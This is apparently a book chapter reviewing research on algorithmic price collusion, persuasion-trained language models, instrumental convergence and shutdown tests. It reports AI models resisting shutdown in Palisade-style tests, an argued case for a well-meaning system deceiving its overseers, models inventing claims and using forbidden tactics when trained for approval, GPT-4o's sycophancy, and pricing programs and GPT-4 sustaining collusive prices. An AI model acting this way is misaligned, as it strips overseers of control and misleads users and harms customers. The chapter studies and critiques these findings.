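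Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, have made the most thorough attempt to decide between these explanations. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off the learning, and found that forcing one program to cut its price set off the same price war. But when they forced a program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In nine pairs out of ten, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same high prices or the same short cycle of prices, so the return to high prices after a forced cut is poor evidence that one program had forgiven the other.

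A rule that punishes every departure could still keep prices high, so the most important question is whether undercutting is profitable. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano's group had found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then held each rival's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable plan against it, including plans that keep deviating for many rounds. Such a plan earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the program did. Calvano's group had found that their programs came very close to the best response, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that test as covering only one-step changes.

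They also gave each program an opponent that charged a high price until it was undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Seventy-seven per cent of the programs undercut this opponent within four rounds and never got the high price back. In this market, the programs' behaviour deters a brief price cut but leaves a cleverer one profitable, and prices stay high largely because neither program tries it. However, the main tests stopped training after a fixed two million rounds, whereas the original experiment continued until the programs' choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. In five pairs trained by the original rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent.

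If their explanation is right, a wider choice of prices should also weaken coordination, because the programs leave more of the table unexplored. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the prices set by their pairs of programs fell from 0.64 with fifteen options to 0.24 with a hundred. This part of the argument is less secure, because Calvano and colleagues still found 70 per cent of the monopoly gain with a hundred prices, though they trained their programs differently and measured profits.

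Customers pay the same either way, but the explanation affects the remedy. If high prices depend on two particular programs having learnt together, a new competitor or a replaced program should bring prices down. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and paired their programs with new partners, the price index fell by 80 per cent. But companies may well leave learning switched on, and in Calvano's experiment programs that kept learning soon returned to high prices.

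### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany has unusually good evidence from a real market because its petrol stations must report price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no one published a list of the stations that used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it by looking for abrupt shifts in pricing that suggested automation, such as more frequent changes and quicker reactions to rivals. They found that most of these shifts came around the time the software spread.

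Those stations might have bought the software because their local markets were already changing, so comparing them with other stations would not isolate its effect. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. In their 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by an average of 9 per cent, and only where a station had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did.

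This pattern is hard to explain by the software's skill at judging demand alone, because a station with no rivals should then have gained too. It suggests that interaction between the programs played a part. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

The researchers did not see the software, so they could not tell whether it had learnt to avoid price cuts or followed a rule that someone had written. A fixed rule to match any cut within minutes, for example, would leave a rival little reason to cut. Market records also do not show how a program would have responded to a price that nobody charged. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, so the German result should not be taken as a real case of what the simulation showed.

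### Language models as price setters

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a version of Calvano's market. In each of 300 rounds, the model received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote down plans for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority, and did not mention cooperating with the competitor, avoiding price wars, or that the competitor was a machine.

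Both sellers quickly charged more than the competitive price. How much more depended on innocuous wording in their instructions. Instructions that warned against actions that "undermine profitability" produced total profits close to a monopolist's. A second version, which mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices, although they still averaged 1.69. This information was not new to GPT-4, so including it probably changed how much weight the model gave it.

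The plans give some idea of why. When they mentioned price wars, it was almost always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. This is good evidence that the plans affect prices. But the effect is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the competitive price and the price that even the second version charged, so avoiding price wars is at most part of the explanation.

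In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-5.2, and the first set of instructions. The result held, with an average price of 1.79. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes related work in which firms run by language models chose how much of each of several goods to produce, and divided the market between them without communicating directly.

High prices are less stable when the sellers differ. When Fish and colleagues gave the two versions of the instructions to opposing sellers, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the lower price earned more, so its rival's owner would have good reason to copy it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two language models told to be patient charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The excess was 36 per cent with three sellers, but fell to 11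 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. A language model paired with a Q-learning program could not sustain coordination at all. The danger therefore seems greatest in markets with two or three sellers who use similar software, as many pairs of petrol stations do.

### A law that looks for an agreement

American law against price-fixing prohibits agreements between competitors. If two shopkeepers watch each other's prices and independently decide not to start a price war, they have generally broken no law. This is sensible because judges would find it hard to tell such restraint from ordinary business, and even harder to order a remedy, since they can hardly tell a shop to ignore a competitor's prices. The rule also seemed safe when people set prices, because coordinating without an agreement was thought to be difficult for them.

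*Learning to Charge More* points out that programs that learn separately fit this exemption. They leave no emails or meetings for a prosecutor to find. Looking for punishment of price cuts, rather than for an agreement, would not fully solve the problem, because some high prices arise without such punishment. A merchant may not know what the program is doing. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it would not.

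Calvano and colleagues note that an agency can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a manager. Officials have also warned companies against pleading ignorance. In a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

The largest case so far involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants accused it and dozens of large landlords of using the software to fix rents. According to Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the law firms for the tenants, the alleged conspiracy included exchanging competitively sensitive information about rents and leasing. This is much closer to an old-fashioned cartel than Calvano's experiment is. If rival landlords all send private figures to one adviser and follow its advice,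 a court can look for an agreement in their dealings with the adviser.

No court has decided whether the tenants were right. The landlords and companies that settled deny wrongdoing, but agreed to pay about $360 million and change their practices. A federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval in October 2026 (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The Justice Department had brought its own case, and a judge approved its settlement with RealPage in May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). That deal, as the department announced it in November 2025, stops the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. A legal expert called the tenants' settlement "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing (quoted in Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

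State legislators have mostly targeted shared software too. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. A narrower New York law, passed in October 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners and recommends what to charge.

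Neither law clearly covers two shops that each train their own program on the other's public prices. Two shops that use the same language model are a harder case. The model might count as a common algorithm in California if each shop gives it the other's prices, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

### Profit is represented, collusion is not

While they are learning, a pair of Q-learning programs adapt in ways that lead to a price that stays well above the competitive level, and they reach such a price again when given a new partner. But they adapt to earn profit, and they would charge less if that earned more. Once they stop learning, they hardly adapt at all, and some wasted the chance to cooperate with a willing opponent.

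Profit is a represented goal, because each program's table stores estimates of it that the program uses to choose prices. Neither table represents high prices for both sellers as a goal. Language models come closer to representing that outcome, since some write down that they should avoid a price war and then act on it, but only as a means to profit.

Sellers may well welcome the high prices, but nobody needs to have wanted them in advance. Customers bear the loss, unlike in the case of the polluted lake, which hurt the farmers who polluted it. The companies that could most easily correct the programs therefore have little reason to do so.

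Correcting a pricing program can be simple. An engineer can retrain a Q-learning program, and a shopkeeper can change a sentence in a language model's instructions, though the effect is not always predictable. When Fish and colleagues told the model to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should have made undercutting more attractive, the average price barely moved. Before intervening, a regulator must establish that the programs are responsible for a high price, which could equally come from high costs or strong demand.

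## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Sellers compete through persuasion as well as price, and they can use language models to write their pitches. Fish and colleagues changed how GPT-4 set prices by rewording its instructions, but a seller can also train a model on what customers choose. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. They concluded that models trained to win over an audience become less honest, and named the effect after Scott Alexander's use of Moloch as an image of destructive competition.

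The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

### Shoppers from Oz

El and Zou collected descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, turned them into sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but truthful. A sales pitch, for example, had to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

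The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing twenty characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor who is sick of his own catchphrase. Each character read two pitches for the same product, wrote down some thoughts and had to choose one to buy.

In the simpler of two training methods, the model wrote two pitches, and training made it more likely to write the one that most of the audience preferred. The other method also trained the model to predict what each character had written about the pitches. It minimised

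−log P(winning pitch | product) − Σ log P(comment | product, both pitches),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text and the sum covers all twenty comments. The simpler method used only the first term. Neither term compares the pitch with the facts, and the shoppers saw only the pitches. A false claim therefore cost the model nothing unless it sounded wrong.

GPT-4o then judged 1,024 new pitches, speeches or posts from each model by answering yes-or-no questions. For sales, the question was whether the pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trading. One flagged pitch praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description did not mention silicone. "Disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source, such as a post giving 80 deaths where the article said at least 78. This definition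 misses false claims without numbers and counts true figures that the model drew from outside the source.

### What the percentages mean

The 6.3 per cent sales increase measures how often the audience preferred the trained model's pitch, not how many more goods were sold. When the audience had to choose between a pitch by the trained model and one by the same model before training, it chose the trained model's 56.3 per cent of the time, 6.3 points more than half. The deception figures are relative increases, mostly from a low base. The abstract also combines results from different models, and the table below lists those results separately.

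| Market, model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
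| Social media, Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The sales and election pairs each combine results from different models. The model with the 6.3-point sales gain made only 5.7 per cent more deceptive pitches. In elections, combining models slightly understates the problem, since the model with the largest gain in votes invented 26.2 per cent more figures. The social media pair comes from a single model. After the same training, Llama also became more popular, but it invented fewer figures than before.

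The sales result is particularly weak because the 14 per cent rise comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three rounds of judging. Its percentages correspond to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards. The social media result for Qwen is much more solid, with about 17 flagged posts before training and 49 after, and hardly any variation between rounds. A reader commenting on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* mocked the "spurious precision" of figures like 188.6 per cent. The complaint is fair, but almost three times as many invented figures is a large change even after rounding. The abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML still gives El and Zou's original percentages.

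El and Zou checked the judge, GPT-4o, by labelling 100 examples themselves, and their labels matched its labels on 88. This is reassuring about clear cases, but less so about rare ones. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those mistakes would make up over a third of the sales pitches it flagged, and a check of about ten honest pitches would probably miss them. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Again, the trained models won more often, and deceptive marketing and populist language increased. But invented figures in election speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which had risen with the first audience, fell slightly.

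Real people also seem to prefer the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, and 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2 per cent, favoured the trained model, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. Deception can hardly explain this preference, because at a rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the 49 descriptions would have contained a deceptive claim. It can hardly explain the gain in simulated sales either. Training raised the share of flagged pitches by 0.3 percentage points, so even if every extra one had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain.

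### Competition, or just approval?

The two competitors in each training round were drafts by the same model, so the training resembled a teacher choosing the livelier of a pupil's two essays more than it resembled a market. No rival seller learnt from its defeats, and no honest seller went out of business. To find out what competition adds, researchers would have to train one model against a rival that is also learning and another on ratings alone, then compare them.

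The follow-up paper *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to the second half of that comparison. It used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had to work from a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played the juror and stated its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

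With a juror who started at 10 per cent, the smallest prosecutor reached about 59 per cent before training and 96 per cent after it. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, although they had never trained on those tasks. No prosecutor had a rival, so rewarding persuasion was enough to produce the effect. These results call for some caution because the same model served as both juror and auditor, and might have the same blind spots in both roles.

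In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models bid against each other for fifty imaginary contracts. Each model had a private profile of its real abilities. In the simplest version, each made a single offer without seeing the other's, and no instruction allowed or forbade lying. The bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of cases. Some were then allowed to lie and to rewrite their own instructions after seeing how a contest had gone. One model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent, and it made more false claims. But deception was already very common when bidders knew only that they had a rival, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much of it the rivalry caused.

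Competition matters more outside the experiment, because it gives companies a reason to train models this way. Suppose two shops each have half the customers, and one starts using a model that raises its share to 56 per cent. The other loses about one in eight of its customers. If it trains its own model in response, each shop has half the customers again, and all of them read slightly less honest pitches. This would be a multipolar trap, but on El and Zou's figures it would be easy to escape. Because so little of the gain came from deception, a shop could check its pitches for false claims and keep most of its new customers.

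Discouraging improper tactics limited the prosecutors' persuasiveness more. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from a prosecutor's reward for each improper tactic it used, the number of such tactics fell by more than half, but training improved persuasiveness by only about a quarter, compared with about three quarters in the smaller model when every tactic was allowed. A prosecutor has a weak case to strengthen, whereas most products on Amazon presumably have real merits to describe.

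### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Audience approval has shaped systems that millions of people use. In early 2023 Twitter, now called X, chose which tweets to show by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared these choices with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users that February and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets, which they saw in random order.

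Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied for the chronological tweets. A difference of around 0.2 is usually considered small. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (0.18), although Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer.

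This is better evidence than a simulated audience, because the tweets and readers were real and the comparison partly controls for whom people chose to follow. But it covers only the first ten tweets at one time, and the volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Other studies have found no lasting effect of such rankings on political attitudes.

Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell. But the drop in hostility was mainly in tweets attacking the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The re-sorting had only about twenty tweets to choose from, which may have included few polite ones from opponents.

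Twitter's ranking algorithm could favour an angry tweet only if somebody had posted one, whereas a language model can write whatever text its audience rewards.

### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI released such a model on 24 and 25 April 2025. This update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

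The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thought the new reward probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that separated the causes, so it is plausible but unproven that the new reward was the main cause.

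A small group of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. A trial that relies on approval is a poor way to detect a model that has become too good at winning approval, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

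OpenAI noticed the problem within two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. Wells Fargo took fourteen years to abandon its sales goals. OpenAI could reverse course faster because it had an older version ready to restore, and because its executives had not spent years promoting flattery to investors as a strategy, as Wells Fargo's had done with sales.

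### Who wanted the false claims?

The people involved mostly wanted the approval, not the falsehoods. Shopkeepers want customers, Twitter wanted people to stay on the site, and OpenAI wanted users to like its answers. El and Zou told their models to keep to the facts, and OpenAI's published rules discouraged flattery.

The models had a represented goal at least in the sense that their instructions mentioned it. A model told to write a pitch that makes people buy has those words in its input as it writes. The training process also adapts to whatever the audience rewards. After training, a model that writes one pitch per product gets no reply to adapt to, unlike the prosecutor, who could respond to what the juror had just said.

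It is much less clear whether a model represents a false claim as false and uses it for that reason. Deception was hardly a final goal of El and Zou's sales model, since 97% of its pitches were not flagged. In sales, it looks more like a by-product. Shoppers may like concrete details, and a model that learns to supply more of them will sometimes add one that isn't in the product description.

In the courtroom, the prosecutor more plausibly invented claims as a means of persuading the juror, since false claims were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Wei and colleagues therefore tested whether the prosecutor knew that its claims were false. They showed it an invented claim and the evidence, and asked whether the claim was true. In a second version, they put the prosecutor back in the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupted to ask the same question and demanded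 a truthful answer.

The model identified some of its claims as invented and treated others as fact. It made more mistakes when it was back in its role. Claims invented late in training were easier to identify, but models that had trained for longer identified fewer of any given set. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the invented claims were deception and others were honest errors.

The researchers then trained models to spot invented claims. The models learnt to do this almost perfectly but used about as many improper tactics as before. So a model may be able to identify a false claim when asked and still not use that ability while arguing. Other models had a list of forbidden tactics in their instructions. In their written reasoning, they recognised what was forbidden, but they used those tactics anyway.

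The prosecutor's inventions are best described as a means that training found and that the model only sometimes represented as a means. Like the digger wasp's routine, they exist because they worked, whether or not the model had that in mind. This explains why teaching the model to recognise falsehoods made little difference, while a penalty in the reward made a large one.

However, a penalty works only against behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. This one was less effective against distortion than against bullying the juror. Developers can also refuse to let others train their models for some purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election speeches as unsafe but accepted the sales pitches and social media posts.

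## Why an agent with almost any goal might seek power, and what shutdown tests show

Penalties in training miss whatever developers have not thought to measure, so it would help to predict what a capable system will do to reach its goal, even before anyone knows the goal. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would do some of the same things, because the same few means help with almost any goal. On this view, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving or owning anything. Omohundro described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

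### Different goals, the same means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) gave the argument its standard form, which rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a brilliant machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

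Bostrom can accept that such a machine would be clever enough to see that its goal is pointless, because seeing this may not change what it pursues. But the thesis covers only what is possible, not how likely any particular goal is. As Gallow notes, a system that people train for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing. How training produces goals is therefore a separate question.

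The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five, and the machine that calculates pi has a reason to pursue each. It calculates nothing while it is off, so it should preserve itself. If somebody changed its goal to counting grains of sand, it would later calculate fewer digits, so it should protect its current goal. A better mind would find faster methods, better technology would get more digits from each unit of electricity, and more resources would let it run more computers.

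Omohundro's list is similar but also includes a drive to avoid "counterfeit utility". For example, a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi has no reason to tamper with the counter that records them, because a false reading would not produce more digits.

Survival matters to the machine only as a means to its goal, not because it fears death, so it should accept being switched off if a faster machine will take over the work. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the goal-protection argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be fully rational about means without preserving its goals.

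### Three times in four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of the thesis, because critics had said that people who feared power-seeking machines were just imagining them as human. A small example gives the idea. An agent stands before two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a room from which it can go on to any one of three outcomes, A, B or C. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward between 0 and 1 at random for each of the four outcomes, independently of the others. The agent then heads for whichever outcome has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is best one time in four, and the agent avoids shutdown with probability

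3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

With a hundred outcomes behind the second door, the figure rises to 99 per cent.

The result holds however we draw the rewards, as long as we treat the outcomes alike. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. Each goal that makes shutdown best has three variants that do not, made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, B or C. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies the same count to Pac-Man. If the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple, there are two goals that make survival best for every one that makes death best. The theorems extend this kind of counting to agents that move through many situations over time.

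Several assumptions do the work:

- **Ignorance about the goal.** The count treats every outcome as equally likely to be the favourite. If designers have trained an agent to value obeying a request to stop, shutdown no longer stands on a par with A, B and C. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they think it may be hard to find one that avoids the problem.
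- **A free choice later on.** Suppose the second door led to A, B or C at random. The agent would then compare shutdown with the average of the other three, and would prefer shutdown half the time.
- **Patience.** An agent that cares only about its very next step compares one room with another, so the choices beyond the second door give it no reason to go there.
- **Competence.** The original theorems cover agents that always find the best plan in a finite world that they can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli relax this to any way of making decisions that a change of settings can redirect from shutdown towards the larger set of outcomes. Even picking outcomes at random avoids shutdown three times in four here, simply because there are more of the others.

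The example also lets the agent avoid shutdown at no cost or risk. Suppose instead that its attempt succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in something worth 0 to it. Let *M* be the highest of the three rewards behind the second door, which averages ¾. The agent resists only if the reward for shutdown is below *sM*, and a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a chance of exactly *sM* of being below it. Averaging over *M*, the chance that the agent resists is

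¾ × *s*.

An agent with an even chance of success resists only 37.5 per cent of the time, and it is more likely to resist than not only when its chance of success exceeds two in three. Good security therefore makes such an agent less likely to try to resist, as well as less likely to succeed.

Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. This doesn't follow from the count, because an agent that avoids the first door keeps three outcomes open without taking anything from anyone.

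### What a random agent would choose

Gallow begins by pointing out a gap in Bostrom's thesis, which is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to upgrade its mind or gather resources first, because that would only delay the milk.

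To find out what an agent would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, because any desires that favour the first have equally likely opposites that favour the second. This is why a door that leads to A, B or C at random has no advantage over shutdown. But a one-off choice leaves out the chance to put oneself in a better position for later, which matters most to Bostrom's argument.

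Gallow finds three biases when Sia chooses among several acts or makes choices in sequence. She is somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave less to chance. If an act might lead to many different results, the good and bad ones average out and its value is near the middle, while an act with one certain result is more likely to be the best available (or the worst). Sia also tends to preserve her own desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

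An agent can be biased towards having choices but not towards survival, even though shutdown removes every choice, because the biases can conflict. A bid for power is part of many possible plans, which favours it, but those plans leave a lot to chance, which counts against it. Gallow says he has no idea which effect will be stronger in a given case. In the example with two doors, nothing is left to chance, so the extra choices determine the result. Gallow's results therefore don't overturn the three-in-four figure, but they make it a poor guide to situations where the consequences of staying on are hard to predict. The bias towards preserving desires also remains, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a system's goals after building it.

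In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that it could bring about. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position would also improve the agent's odds of getting what it wants, whatever that is, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

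Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can normally do nothing and get the same result as if it had been shut down. Staying on therefore adds options and removes none. Gallow considers results of this kind close to true by definition, like saying that free birthday candles are worth having. Tarsney answers that they are still informative, because an agent that will take risks for power behaves differently from one that accepts it only when it has nothing to lose.

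In practice, though, the options in one position rarely include all the options in another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, with one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others prefers the first position, because it guarantees a good result and the second gives only five chances in six. An agent that cares about just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it an even chance instead of one in three. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

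The prediction is strongest for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost anything it wanted with near certainty. Almost any agent would seek that power unless it already expected to do well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. Scott Alexander's "gardener for the universe", the superintelligence that he hopes will end destructive competition, would be in this position. In a world where many powerful agents limit one another, seeking power is riskier, and the thesis may predict very little.

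Power also doesn't have to come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each therefore has complete power over the pizza. They compete for power only if they want different toppings and refuse to give way. But the catastrophe Bostrom fears requires a system to take power from people, and Tarsney leaves open when agents with random goals would have reason to do that.

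### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad questions what this shows about systems that people will actually build. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, and he thinks the theorems do little to support it.

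Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the other door still leads to three, the same counting method implies that an agent with random goals will choose Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. Such agents would then be easy to make safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all hundred states as much the same. But then the number of outcomes depends on how somebody chose to describe them, and we can conclude little from counting shutdown as one outcome.

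This seems to me the most damaging objection to the numbers, though it does less harm to Omohundro's informal argument.

A machine that wants digits of pi gets none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has.

Real systems may not have goals like that. Some later theorems assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learnt any goal that fits its behaviour in training, so it could pursue almost anything in a new situation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible for current AI. He argues that a model that has learnt not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it is unfamiliar, since the model has learnt something about theft. He also asked the language model GPT-4o about an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so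 that it can run more trials. GPT-4o said it would not do this and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer shows that a language model can represent what is wrong with such a plan, which a 1971 chess program could not do, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do. For example, the models that Wei and colleagues trained as courtroom prosecutors learnt to spot false claims but kept using improper tactics.

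Good values may not be enough either. Clark considers a system that sincerely aims at human welfare and regards that goal as settled. It has no reason to harm humanity, but the people who can override it are a tiny fraction of those whose welfare it counts. By its own standards, deceiving or flattering those few people does almost no harm and protects a project it believes in. Wells Fargo's managers misled their board in much the same way. Clark concedes that this argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. The argument also fails for a system that thinks its overseers might be right to stop it.

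### Shutdown tests and their wording

Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models respond when somebody tries to switch them off. The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. In an early version of the test, Palisade reported that OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it.

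Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a fuller study of thirteen models in 2026. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. The rates changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

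Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. The original set-up gives a model a task to finish and a warning that it will not be able to finish, without saying which matters more. In 2025 they tested three leading models with clear instructions to carry on as normal and let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system. A model that badly wanted to survive should have resisted more in that case.

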